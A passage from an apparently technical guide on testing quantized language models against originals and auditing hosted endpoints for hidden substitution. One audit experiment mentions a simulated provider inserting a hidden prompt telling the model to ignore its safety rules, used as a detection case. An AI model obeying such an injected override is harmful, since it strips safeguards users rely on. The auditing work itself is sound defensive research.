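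Output limits can cut off an answer or a tool call. OpenRouter does not count a cut-off tool call as the provider's error when the user's limit caused it. Some endpoints finish normally but return hidden reasoning without an answer. In one of Moustafa's examples, the service reported success after 345 tokens but returned nothing to show the user.

Faults of this kind are most common when a model is new. OpenRouter reports that differences between providers peak at launch, while serving software still needs changes for new templates and formats. *Provider Variance* (Clark, 2025) describes large differences between providers of gpt-oss-120b six days after its release. These had narrowed considerably by the following month. The released weights had not changed, so better serving software is the most likely reason. An early score may therefore reflect a provider's software more than its choice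 of precision.

### Intent and commercial interests

Measuring the effect of precision on a hosted service requires changing only the number of bits and keeping the provider, software, template and settings the same. Patodiya could do this with downloaded files. None of the surveys of hosted models did, because only the provider controls those choices. Migdał's laboratory tests of Qwen3.8 27B show that 4-bit precision need not cause a visible loss, but they do not show what any provider is running.

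Intent is even harder to establish. A provider might quantize a model to save money, believe from its own tests that nothing has been lost, or fail to notice a faulty template, and all three could produce the same scores. Clark, writing for OpenRouter, says the company doesn't believe any of its providers ever intentionally compromised quality. OpenRouter knows the providers well, but it also depends on them for the service it sells. In 2025, it held back its full data on tool calls so that providers could respond first, and it has since published its benchmark scores.

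Other sources also have a stake in the findings. Together AI sells access to quantized models and describes 8-bit models as "nearly free" of quality loss for most chat. Percy Liang, one of the three researchers behind *Model Equality Testing*, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed the paper's tests. The paper discloses this connection and states that the company did not see the results before publication. Moustafa is a paying customer and has a reason to want better service, though the scores come from OpenRouter.

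## Testing a compressed model against the original

A deployer who can run both the full-precision reference and the compressed model can compare them on the same inputs under the same conditions. The tests below start with the quickest, so a broken file fails within minutes and only plausible candidates go on to the longer tests. The deployer should decide the largest acceptable loss on each test before seeing any results.

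### The file, the template and the scoring program

Both models need the same chat template, temperature, token limit, software and hardware, and the file's checksum should match the publisher's. A few questions with known answers will then reveal a model that hardly works, as 15 coding tasks did for broken files in the Ollama library.

Fluent text does not show that a compressed model still works correctly. In *Catching broken open-weight quants before they ship*, Alfred and Bob (2026) describe a 50-prompt check for local model files. To test it, they set up a fluent, confident model that got none of the known answers right, while three working models got 80 to 90% of them. The faulty model never repeated itself, and the perplexity of its own output was a healthy 1.02. Perplexity on a model's own output mainly measures its confidence, so it is a weaker check than perplexity on a fixed text.

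The scoring program can create differences too. Kurt's 4-bit Q4_K_M file of Llama-3.1-8B scored 77.4% on GSM8K when the program searched flexibly for the answer, but 14.5% when it required a strict format. The 5-bit Q5_0 file scored 79.1% and 37.7%. Strict scoring widened the gap between the two files from 1.7 points to 23.2. In Hu's experiment on tool failures, the 8-bit version of the same model led the 4-bit version by 28.3 points under one prompt. When Hu rescored the same logs with a stricter parser, the 8-bit version trailed by 15.0 points. A release test is fairest when it uses the same parser as the finished product.

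A large drop in score at 4 bits is a reason to check the software running the model before attributing the drop to rounding. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) found that a 4-bit Llama-3.3-70B scored 17.7% in vLLM, while the original scored 57.2%. The loss was much smaller when they spot-checked the same file in another program, so they suspect a bug in vLLM.

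### Next-token probabilities on the same text

Next, the deployer feeds both models the same text and compares their next-token predictions at every position, without having either model write its own continuation. The text should resemble text from the intended use and include long reasoning written by the reference model.

The two models don't have to fit in memory together, because the deployer can save the original model's predictions before running the compressed one. In *Displacement Is Not Direction*, Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026) calculate that storing a full set of predictions from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B takes about 485 KB per position, while storing only the 60 most likely tokens takes 480 bytes. For a million positions, that is roughly 500 GB compared with less than half a gigabyte. The perplexity tool in llama.cpp can calculate KL divergence for GGUF files.

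The mean divergence can hide a few large changes, so the deployer should also look at the 1% of positions with the highest divergence and read the text around the largest ones. The numbers don't measure how much a change harms the answer, and one wrong digit can make the whole answer wrong while a semicolon in place of a comma may do no harm. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026) found that a model's certainty about a token predicts how likely the token is to change, but barely predicts how much the change will hurt the answer.

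Small divergences are easy to miscalculate. According to *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026), converting a model's FP16 logits to BF16 before the calculation changed the measured divergence for 8-bit models by 31 to 124%. Comparing the original model's outputs with its own outputs on another machine or at another batch size shows how much divergence arises without compression.

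KL divergence is also hard to compare across models and texts. Almeida Felicio examined pairs of compressed models that came from different settings and whose shares of changed tokens differed by at least 10%. KL divergence was lower for the model with more changed tokens in 11% of pairs, and total variation was lower for that model in 1%.

In *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models*, Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh (2026) subtract total variation from 1 to get an expected acceptance rate. At a rate of 0.99, the two models would pick the same token 99% of the time if their random choices were matched as closely as possible. Helcig and colleagues consider a compressed model with this rate practically indistinguishable from the original, though the two would still differ on about 50 of every 5,000 tokens.

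This step detects damaged weights and unexpectedly large rounding errors, but not errors that grow as a model continues from its own output. It also doesn't show whether a changed token makes the answer better or worse.

### Which cheap measure predicts lost accuracy

Researchers disagree about how much to trust a low KL divergence. *G²PTQ* (2026) calls KL divergence more dependable than perplexity or question-answering accuracy. Helcig and colleagues found that accuracy on standard tests falls roughly in proportion to KL divergence when the loss is small.

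Nikolić and colleagues tested whether divergence from the original model tracks average scores, using 28 quantized files of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 41 of Devstral-Small-2-24B, a coding model. Across all files, higher divergence went with lower scores (rank correlations of −0.72 and −0.86). Among the files closest to the original, the correlations were 0.00 and −0.24, neither significant. Thirteen other measures did no better, including perplexity, the share of unchanged top tokens and the 99th percentile of KL divergence.

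The near-original groups had only 17 and 16 files, and differences between such files may be smaller than the noise in the benchmarks, so a weak relationship could have gone undetected. All four researchers work at ByteShape, which makes quantized files and has an interest in how people rank them. Still, the result is a good reason not to choose between two near-original files by the third decimal place of their KL divergence.

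In one partial exception, lower divergence went with higher scores among the near-original files (correlation −0.51) when the Qwen model reasoned before answering grade-school math problems shown as pictures. This hints that divergence may be more informative for long reasoning, but it is one result among many. On present evidence, KL divergence is a good low-compute test for rejecting damaged files, but no low-compute test reliably ranks the good ones.

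### Paired questions

The deployer should then give both models the same questions and count how many answers change from right to wrong ($d$) and from wrong to right ($g$). Over $N$ questions, accuracy changes by $(g-d)/N$. Nikolić and colleagues found that KL divergence mostly tracks the total $d+g$, which explains why it is a poor indicator of whether accuracy rose or fell.

Kübler and colleagues use a version of McNemar's test, a method from 1947. If the two models are equally accurate, each flip is like a coin toss, equally likely to go either way. The test calculates the chance of getting at least as many losses as the deployer observed. These are some of their results for Llama-3.1-8B on 25,282 questions:

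| Version | Answers flipped (%) | Change in accuracy (points) | Chance of such a result if equally accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, run again | 1.3 | +0.02 | 0.63 |
| 16-bit, on a different graphics processor | 2.7 | +0.14 | 0.92 |
| FP8 weights and activations | 8.7 | +0.04 | 0.60 |
| FP8 cache and attention | 9.0 | −0.79 | 0.00002 |
| 4-bit weights | 12.6 | −1.73 | Below 0.00000000000001 |

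The two FP8 versions had almost the same number of flips, but only one lost accuracy. A rule that rejects any model with more than 5% flips would have rejected both.

Pooling all the questions can hide damage to one skill, so Kübler and colleagues add a test of the largest drop. A version with 8-bit weights passed the pooled test (p = 0.21) but failed this one (p = 0.014). Their script works with the LM Evaluation Harness, a common open-source testing program. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that also makes paired comparisons and corrects for running many tests at once.

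Questions that both models always answer the same way use compute without helping to compare the models. Mehboob and colleagues left out the hardest problems in their coding benchmark because every model scored zero on them. Kübler and colleagues ran the original model ten times on MMLU-Pro and dropped the questions it got right every time or wrong every time. That nearly halved the test but kept 86 to 89% of the flips in two compressed versions. Scores on the shortened test can't be compared with published ones.

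### How many questions to ask

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of questions $n$:

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\,V}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\delta$ is the loss the deployer wants to detect, and $V$ is the variance of the difference for a single question. The $z$ terms depend on the acceptable risks of error. At the 5% level, the test gives a false positive 5% of the time when there is no difference, and with 80% power it detects a real loss of size $\delta$ 80% of the time. For these choices, the squared sum is $(1.96+0.84)^2$, or about 7.85.

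Suppose accuracy falls from 80% to 78%, so $\delta$ is 0.02. If each model answers a separate sample of questions, the two variances add up:

$$V = 0.80\times0.20 + 0.78\times0.22 = 0.3316$$

The formula then gives about 6,500 questions per model. If both models answer the same questions, and 6% of answers turn wrong while 4% turn right, the variance is much smaller:

$$V = 0.06 + 0.04 - 0.02^2 = 0.0996$$

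This requires about 1,950 questions. Pairing helps because most questions are easy for both models or hard for both, and those cancel out.

The number of paired questions required rises with the number of flips. If 11% of answers turned wrong and 9% turned right, detecting the same 2-point loss would take about 3,900 paired questions. A small pilot run can estimate the flip rate. Related questions, such as translations of one problem, provide less information than independent ones. Miller found that accounting for this nearly doubled the margin of error on a multilingual math test.

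Showing that the two models are equally good requires an equivalence test. Kaplan accepts a compressed model only if the whole 90% confidence interval lies within a limit set in advance.

### Several answers to each question

When a model samples its tokens, it may solve a problem on one run and fail on the next. Kaplan ran the unmodified Qwen2.5-7B twice on 40 hard math and programming problems, and the outcomes matched on only 31. Comparing a single run of the original with a single run of a compressed model could easily lead someone to mistake this variation for damage. Running the original twice shows how many outcomes to expect to change without compression.

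Averaging several answers to each question reduces this noise. In one of Miller's examples, the smallest loss that a 198-question test can detect falls from 13.2 points with one answer per question to 7.5 points with ten. The remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of questions, so each further answer helps less. The deployer should calculate one average per question, because repeated answers to the same question can't be counted as separate questions.

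Setting the temperature to zero would remove most of the randomness, but the test would then measure the model at a setting people won't use. Miller advises against it, and low temperatures made one 3-bit reasoning model repeat itself endlessly. In *Quantization-Aware Distillation for NVFP4 Inference Accuracy Recovery*, Xin, Priyadarshi and colleagues (2026) gave most of their models 48 attempts at each AIME problem and 20 at each GPQA Diamond question to test reasoning.

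### Long reasoning and tool use

Tests that use only short questions can miss most of the damage from compression. In Kaplan's comparison, where a judge model rated answers on a seven-point scale, a 3-bit version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.1 points lower than the original on arithmetic word problems and 1.1 points lower on multi-step math.

Tests with long outputs need the same token limit as real use. Alimaskina, Rudas and colleagues (2026), in *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models*, ran 16-bit and 2-bit versions of Qwen3-32B on GPQA Diamond with limits of 4,000, 8,000 and 32,000 tokens. The 16-bit model became more accurate as the limit rose. The 2-bit model wrote much more but hardly improved, so a test with a short limit would have understated both the gap in accuracy and the extra tokens the 2-bit model used.

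For each answer, the deployer should record whether it is correct, how many tokens it took, whether it reached the token limit and whether the model repeated itself. When Alimaskina and colleagues compared 16-bit and 2-bit models, larger losses of accuracy went with larger increases in repetition (a correlation of −0.85) and in answers that reached the limit (−0.83). These signs are less useful for milder compression, where a model can lose accuracy without writing longer answers.

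It also helps to check whether an unfinished answer already contains the right result. If it does, the model has failed to stop, and better control of its output may help. Otherwise, the model has failed to find a solution.

Tests of agents need to record each tool call as well as the final score, because the final score did not show the extra failed calls in the experiment by Jang and colleagues. Both versions of a model also need to attempt the same tasks. When Hu scored each version of Llama-3.1-8B only on the tasks it could complete without tool failures, the 4-bit version led by 17.5 points under one prompt, but the two versions scored the same on a shared set of tasks.

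Generic tool tests may not reflect how a model performs in the deployer's own work. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) cites a study by Dong and colleagues in which 4-bit quantization reduced performance by 1 to 3% on tool use and workflow planning, but by 10 to 15% on real-world applications. A few dozen tasks from that work are therefore worth adding, even if they are too few to detect a small loss.

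### Refusals and over-refusals

Refusals need a direct test, which quality scores and perplexity cannot replace. The deployer should send the original and compressed models the same harmful requests, using the product's own system instructions, and count the refusals lost and gained. A second set, made up of harmless requests that sound dangerous, measures over-refusal. The screen based on refusal wording can help decide which of many model files to test first, but it requires collecting the same replies.

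Kadadekar's thresholds were meant for sorting 51 versions and are too loose for a release decision. If the refusal rate fell from 95% to 86%, the model would comply with 14% of harmful requests instead of 5%, but the 9-point fall would not reach the 10-point threshold for a hidden danger. The category for over-refusal also requires a fall in quality, so it would exclude a model that writes as well as before but refuses more harmless requests.

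People should read the changed replies, at least when a keyword count and a judge model give different results. Kadadekar flags any version for which the two differ by 20 points or more. Small tests can also miss rare failures. If a compressed model keeps all 300 of the refusals in a test, the true rate of lost refusals could still be about 1%. Tests of single English requests are weak evidence of how a model handles long conversations, other languages or jailbreaks, so a product that will encounter those needs separate tests.

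### An invented release decision

Suppose a company wants to run a reasoning model with 8 billion weights on its staff's laptops. Compressing the weights to 4 bits would shrink the model from 16 GB to 5 GB. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Test | Limit set in advance | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on company documents | Rise of 3% | 8.00 to 8.16, a rise of 2% | Pass |
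| Mean KL divergence | 0.05 | 0.03 | Pass |
| 2,000 short paired questions | Loss of 2 points | 70 turned wrong and 62 right, a loss of 0.4 points (at most 1.3) | Pass |
| 250 long problems, 8 answers each | Loss of 2 points | 71.0% to 64.5%, a loss of 6.5 points (at least 4.0) | Fail |
| Unfinished answers to the long problems | 3% | 2% to 9% | Fail |
| 500 harmful requests | 15 refusals lost | 9 lost, 5 gained | Pass |
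| 250 harmless requests | 10 more refused | 12 refused before, 15 after | Pass |

The figures in brackets are 95% confidence limits. A company that checked only perplexity and short questions would have released this file.

Unfinished answers rose by 7 points, about as much as accuracy fell. The company therefore doubles the token limit from 16,000 to 32,000, but 8% of answers still do not finish, and many of those are loops. The company could release the file for short questions only, but its staff need help with long ones, so it looks for a remedy.

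### Choosing a remedy

Better calibration is the easiest remedy because it only requires quantizing the model again, using calibration text that resembles the intended use. For reasoning models, that text should include long solutions. Earlier experiments showed that the gain can be large at 3 bits, but a model calibrated on problems like those in the test may look better than it is, so the final test should use new problems.

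Another remedy is to give sensitive layers more bits. Helcig and colleagues measure how much each group of layers affects the model's predictions at widths from 2 to 8 bits. Their program then finds the smallest combination of widths that meets a chosen target. Llama-3.3-70B kept its accuracy on standard benchmarks, within normal sampling variation, at an average of 3.59 bits per weight. Across their models, an expected acceptance rate of 0.99 required 5 to 6 bits per weight, so preserving benchmark scores takes less precision than preserving the model's predictions.

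Sometimes a different number format is enough. If a group of weights runs from −0.8 to 1.2, a grid centered on zero has to cover −1.2 to 1.2, which raises the variance of the rounding error by 44%. Adding an offset avoids this increase by letting the grid cover only the range the weights use. For Llama-3.1-8B, Helcig and colleagues reached a rate of 0.99 at 5.5 bits with offsets and 7.0 bits without.

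Short retraining takes more compute but can recover most of a moderate loss. Xin and colleagues at Nvidia compared ordinary quantization-aware training to distillation from the 16-bit original. The table shows percentage accuracy on the AIME 2025 problems.

| Model | 16-bit | NVFP4, no retraining | NVFP4, ordinary training | NVFP4, distillation | Tokens for distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
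| Llama Nemotron Super, 49B | 46.0 | 32.3 | 41.5 | 45.6 | 0.3 billion |
| Nemotron Nano V2, 9B | 71.1 | 69.8 | 67.1 | 71.5 | 6 billion |
| AceReason Nemotron, 7B | 63.5 | 58.7 | 46.1 | 62.0 | 0.8 billion |

Ordinary training harmed the 7B model, which had learned much of its reasoning through reinforcement learning. The new training used older example solutions, and imitating them can undo what the model gained from reinforcement learning. Perplexity might not reveal such a change. After ordinary training, the 49B model had the same average loss on held-out text as the original, 0.408, but its KL divergence from the original was 0.311. With distillation instead, the divergence was 0.004. The distillation scores may be slightly inflated, because Xin and colleagues used benchmark results to choose among ten saved versions of each model.

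Retraining has limits at very low precision. *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) used distillation to retrain small Qwen3 models quantized to about 2.8 and 1.9 bits per weight. On average, the models regained 86% of their original performance on short questions, but much less on long derivations.

A deployer with enough memory for both models can also use the original as a backup. Alimaskina and colleagues detect when a 2-bit model starts repeating itself, then either accept an answer it has already given or pass the problem to the 16-bit model. This raised Qwen3-8B's score on MATH-500 from 17.2% to 74.2%. The method saves time but not memory, so it would not help on a laptop.

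The last option is a smaller model at full precision. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that this is often worse than a larger compressed model that uses the same memory. It becomes attractive when the larger model loops or stops refusing requests that the original refused, and no other remedy works. KL divergence from the larger model is a poor measure of a smaller one's quality, so the deployer has to compare the two on paired questions, long tasks and refusals.

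In the invented case, the company keeps the most sensitive layers at 8 bits, which increases the file from 5 GB to 6 GB. It then tests the original and the new file on 600 fresh long problems, with eight answers each. The loss is 0.6 points, with a 95% upper limit of 1.9, and 2% of answers do not finish. Changing the layers could also have changed the refusals, so the company repeats the refusal tests before it releases the file.

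## Checking a hosted model from outside

Users of a hosted model cannot inspect its weights, but they can compare its answers with those of a copy they trust. Statistical tests on these answers can detect many changes to the model, including some cases of 4-bit quantization. The tests rarely identify the cause of a change, and they do not show whether the answers have become worse.

### Comparing two sets of answers

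The trusted copy is usually the developer's published weights, which the tester runs with the same chat template and sampling settings as the endpoint. The test by Gao and colleagues, which flagged 11 of 31 Llama endpoints in 2024, has four steps:

1. Send the same prompts to the endpoint and the trusted copy several times each, at a temperature that lets the answers vary.
2. Measure the distance between the two sets of answers.
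3. Shuffle the labels, so that each answer lands in one of two new sets at random, and measure the distance again. Repeat this many times to learn what distances chance produces.
4. Conclude that the two models differ if the real distance is larger than, say, 95% of the shuffled ones.

The distance is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). If $y_P$ and $y'_P$ are answers from the trusted copy to one prompt, and $y_Q$ and $y'_Q$ are answers from the endpoint, then

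$$\text{MMD} = E[k(y_P, y'_P)] + E[k(y_Q, y'_Q)] - 2\,E[k(y_P, y_Q)]$$

Here $E$ is an average and $k$ measures how similar two answers are. For $k$, Gao and colleagues count the positions where both answers have the same token. The distance is large when answers resemble others from their own set more than they resemble answers from the other set.

Suppose the trusted copy answers "the red car" and "the red bus", and the endpoint answers "the blue car" and "a blue car". The two trusted answers match in two word positions, as do the endpoint's two answers. The four pairs across the sets match in 2, 1, 1 and 0 positions, an average of 1, so the estimated distance is 2 + 2 − 2 × 1 = 2. The four answers can be split into pairs in two other ways, and both give −1 (an estimate can fall below zero by chance). The real split gives the largest distance, but a random split would do so one time in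 three, so four answers are far too few to show a difference.

The test had a median power of 77.4% with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each. This was measured against simulated changes such as 4-bit and 8-bit rounding and watermarks (hidden patterns that mark text as machine-made). Most endpoints return plain text rather than tokens, so the tester must compare characters, which lowers the power. Each check of a commercial endpoint cost less than a dollar.

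### Asking each question once

A provider can easily recognize a test that sends the same prompt ten times. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) instead describes a test that sends 100 ordinary prompts to the endpoint once each. For each prompt, the trusted copy generates 100 answers, then scores them along with the endpoint's answer. To score an answer, it ranks every possible token at each position from most to least likely, then averages the logarithms of the ranks of the answer's tokens, so answers with many unlikely tokens score high.

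If the endpoint's answer scores higher than 90 of the 100 trusted answers, its percentile is 0.90. If the endpoint runs the same model that produced the trusted answers, the percentiles from the 100 prompts should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. The test flags the endpoint if the percentiles bunch together more than chance would explain.

Zhu and colleagues simulated a provider that sends some share of its requests, from none to all, to a quantized copy of the model. The table shows how often each test detected the substitution, averaged over that range. Both tests used 100 requests to the endpoint.

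| Model | 4-bit copy, rank test (%) | 4-bit copy, MMD (%) | 8-bit copy, rank test (%) | 8-bit copy, MMD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64.2 | 62.5 | 13.2 | 15.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 58.6 | 50.0 | 4.9 | 9.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 39.2 | 21.4 | 4.9 | 4.3 |

The tests allow false alarms 5% of the time, so they were nearly useless against the 8-bit copies of Mistral and Gemma. These misses matter less than the missed 4-bit copies because 8-bit rounding seldom lowers accuracy. Hidden instructions were easier to detect. When the simulated provider added a prompt telling the model to ignore its safety rules, the rank test's average detection rate was 86 to 90%.

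### Random strings and a planned budget

Language models are poor at producing random numbers, and each model's attempts show their own patterns. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) use these patterns to identify models in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* Their test, IRIS, prompts the hosted model for short random strings, such as 16 zeros and ones. A program trained on strings from the trusted copy and from likely substitutes scores each new string by how untypical it is of the trusted copy. IRIS averages the scores to detect a complete replacement. To detect a provider that uses a substitute for only some answers, it counts the strings whose score exceeds a limit.

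Before sending any requests to the suspect endpoint, IRIS also estimates how many it will need. It runs a small trial on known models to measure how quickly the error rate falls as answers accumulate. If the error rate is 20% after one answer and halves with each additional answer, six answers bring it below 1%.

In small Qwen3 models, 4-bit copies became easier to detect as the models grew. The 4-bit copy's strings exceeded the limit 35% of the time for the 0.6B model, 74% for the 1.7B model and 100% for the 4B model. Suppose a provider sends a share $\epsilon$ of requests to a copy whose strings exceed the limit with probability $q$. To see at least one such string with probability $1-\delta$, the tester needs about

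$$m = \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\epsilon q}$$

requests. If the provider sends one request in ten to the 4-bit copy and the tester accepts a 5% chance of missing it, this gives 86 requests for the 0.6B model and 30 for the 4B model.

Those budgets are too small because they ignore false alarms. When Zhang and colleagues compared the 16-bit 0.6B model with itself, about 3% of its strings exceeded the limit. At that rate, 86 answers from an honest provider would include at least one such string 93% of the time. The tester therefore has to check whether more strings exceed the limit than expected, which takes about 450 requests for the same 5% risk of a false alarm and of a missed substitution. If the provider replaces every answer, about 12 requests are enough. Endpoints usually serve much larger models, and the experiment does not show how easily 4-bit copies of those can be detected.

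### False alarms from honest providers

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) argued in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that tests based only on text do not reliably detect quantized copies. They trained classifiers on 10,000 answers from each version of four models, but the classifiers could not distinguish the 8-bit versions from the originals. The MMD test detected quantized copies of smaller models less than 20% of the time. It did better on larger models, but was no better than chance if the provider replaced only a fifth of the answers. Benchmarks did not help much either. On GSM8K, Llama-3-70B scored 88.4% at full precision and 87.5% in FP8, a gap smaller than the variation between runs.

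Differences in serving software can make it look as if a provider has substituted another model when it hasn't. In a test of 100 prompts at temperature zero, no answer from a commercial endpoint exactly matched a local copy's. The MMD distance could be large even for a reputable provider.

Later methods only partly address these criticisms. The rank test detects more 4-bit copies than the MMD test and is less sensitive to formatting. One provider's copy of Mistral-7B left out the space at the start of each answer, and the MMD test flagged it every time. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the MMD test flagged it 21% of the time. The rank test had flagged it only 19% of the time before the space was restored.

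IRIS is more sensitive but still responds to differences in software. Zhang and colleagues used it to compare providers of the same open model and distinguished 14 of 15 pairs. Two of those providers declared FP8 for Mistral Nemo, yet IRIS distinguished them almost perfectly. The only pair it could not distinguish served Llama-3.3-70B in different 16-bit formats. As in the surveys of endpoints, rounding may explain only part of these differences.

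In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) address false alarms. They measure how improbable each answer is under the claimed model, then find the temperature that best fits the whole batch. This removes most of the effect of an unusual temperature or similar setting, which shifts all the answers together. They then count the answers that are still very improbable and compare the count with what the claimed model produces under many legitimate settings. With 200 requests, the method wrongly flagged each of 26 honest endpoints at most 6.9% of the time. When a different model produced 10% of the answers, the method detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. When Mei and colleagues made the MMD and rank tests tolerate the same legitimate settings, neither detected the main substitute.

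However, the method's legitimate settings include 8-bit and 4-bit weights. On short answers, its flag rate for endpoints that declared FP4 was at most 1.3%. It is therefore useful for detecting a different model, but not a quantized copy of the right one. Cai and colleagues' criticism still largely stands, because the method that best tolerates legitimate variation also accepts quantization, and the one most sensitive to 4-bit rounding also reacts to differences in software.

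### What a detected difference means

A missing space, a default instruction or a lower temperature can change the text a model produces, so a difference in text is not evidence of worse reasoning. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) argues that a provider's routine operations can change an endpoint's behavior even when the provider has not replaced the model.

Gao and colleagues' formula can compare accuracy if the tester knows the right answers. If $k$ is 1 when both answers are correct and 0 otherwise, the MMD for each prompt equals the squared difference between the two models' chances of answering correctly. This measure ignores harmless changes in wording, but it has less statistical power because it reduces each answer to right or wrong.

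Passing a test is equally weak evidence that long reasoning is intact. Zhu and colleagues cut answers off at 30 tokens, and Gao and colleagues cut them off at 50 in most of their simulations. A copy that goes wrong only after thousands of tokens could pass either test.

### Closed models and resellers

Developers of closed models do not publish the weights, so outsiders have no trusted copy to run. If a reseller offers such a model, the developer's own endpoint can serve as the reference. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that repeatedly asks both endpoints to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colors, and compares how often each option comes up. Five such questions and 250 requests to the reseller usually revealed a complete substitution. This cost less than five US cents for each of the four models priced in the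 paper. The test cannot distinguish a different model from a hidden instruction or another change in the service.

A user who doubts the developer's own endpoint can only compare its current answers with its earlier ones. This may reveal a change, but it cannot show whether the model ran at full precision to begin with.

### The Kimi Vendor Verifier

Developers of open models can provide a reference themselves. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, began with a tool for checking how other providers' copies of Kimi K2 call software tools. In *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025), the company reported that performance was inconsistent across providers. Its newer Kimi Vendor Verifier, which it describes in *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, has six checks:

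| Check | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Pre-verification | Whether the endpoint enforces the required settings, such as temperature |
| OCRBench | Whether image input works at all, in about five minutes |
| MMMU Pro | Whether the service prepares varied images correctly |
| AIME 2025 | Whether accuracy survives very long answers |
| K2VV ToolCall | Whether the model calls tools when it should, and in the right form |
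| SWE-Bench | Whether the model can complete programming tasks as an agent |

An endpoint has to pass pre-verification before the other tests begin. Moonshot AI found that wrong sampling settings had caused many of the poor scores users reported, so this check prevents testers from blaming quantization for poor scores caused by a wrong temperature.

The AIME problems are included to catch KV cache faults and quantization losses that short tests can miss, since these have more chances to cause a mistake in a long answer. Each answer can be up to 98,304 tokens long, and the score is an average over 32 attempts per problem. Kimi's own service scored 98.4%. A score this high varies little by chance, but most of the problems must be easy for the model, so a slightly weakened copy might still solve them.

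All six checks took about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each. An outside user doesn't need this hardware but has to pay for the answers. Thirty AIME problems with 32 attempts each could use up to 94 million tokens, which is too much for a routine personal check.

Moonshot AI lists scores for its own service as the standard and has said it will keep a public leaderboard of other providers' results. The company gives providers early access to new models so they can fix faults before release. It also competes with those providers to sell access to Kimi, so results that outsiders can reproduce are more convincing than its own comparisons. It has released all of its checks for others to run except the programming test.

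### What providers disclose

OpenRouter's *PublicEndpointQuantization* page lists the precision labels an endpoint can have: INT4, INT8, FP4, FP6, FP8, FP16, BF16, FP32 and "unknown". Of the 37 OpenRouter endpoints that Mei and colleagues examined, ten had no stated precision, including one run by the model's developer.

A single label also does not specify the separate precisions of the weights, activations and KV cache, or how the provider calibrated the model. A business that depends on an endpoint can ask for these details in its contract, along with notice before any of them change.

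Providers could also offer stronger evidence. Some return log-probabilities, which reveal small changes to a model much better than text does, although differences in software and hardware also shift them slightly. A trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor, provides stronger evidence still because it can certify which software and weights it is running. Cai and colleagues found that using one reduced a server's total output speed by about 3% when it handled 64 requests at once. Both options depend on the provider's cooperation, and neither shows that the model is good at a user's task.

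### Checks for ordinary users

A model's answers about its own precision are unreliable. Cai and colleagues found that models gave correct technical details about themselves less than 5% of the time. A small private test is more informative. It might contain 50 questions from the user's own work that have easily verified answers, including some that need long reasoning. The questions should stay private because a provider could recognize those from a public benchmark and send them to a better model.

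The user should first run the test at least twice to see how much the results vary, then repeat it every few weeks and whenever quality seems to drop. For each run, it helps to save the date, provider, settings, full answers and their lengths. Suppose the model gets 43 of 50 answers right in one run and 38 in a later one, because eight answers changed from right to wrong and three from wrong to right. Even if nothing about the service had changed, eight or more of those eleven changes would be from right to wrong about 11% of the time, so the user should repeat the test before complaining or switching providers.

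These comparisons only work if the requests keep going to the same provider. On OpenRouter, a user can name a provider and turn off automatic fallback to others. The user should also keep the temperature, reasoning effort and token limit fixed, and record the provider's declared precision each time. If the score falls, running the same questions through another provider can help show whether the problem is specific to the first one.

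Even a stable score does not guarantee that the next answer is right. When a mistake would be serious, the user can run the code against tests, redo a calculation with a calculator or spreadsheet, or look up the original document. Asking the same endpoint to check its own answer is less reliable, because the same fault may affect both replies.
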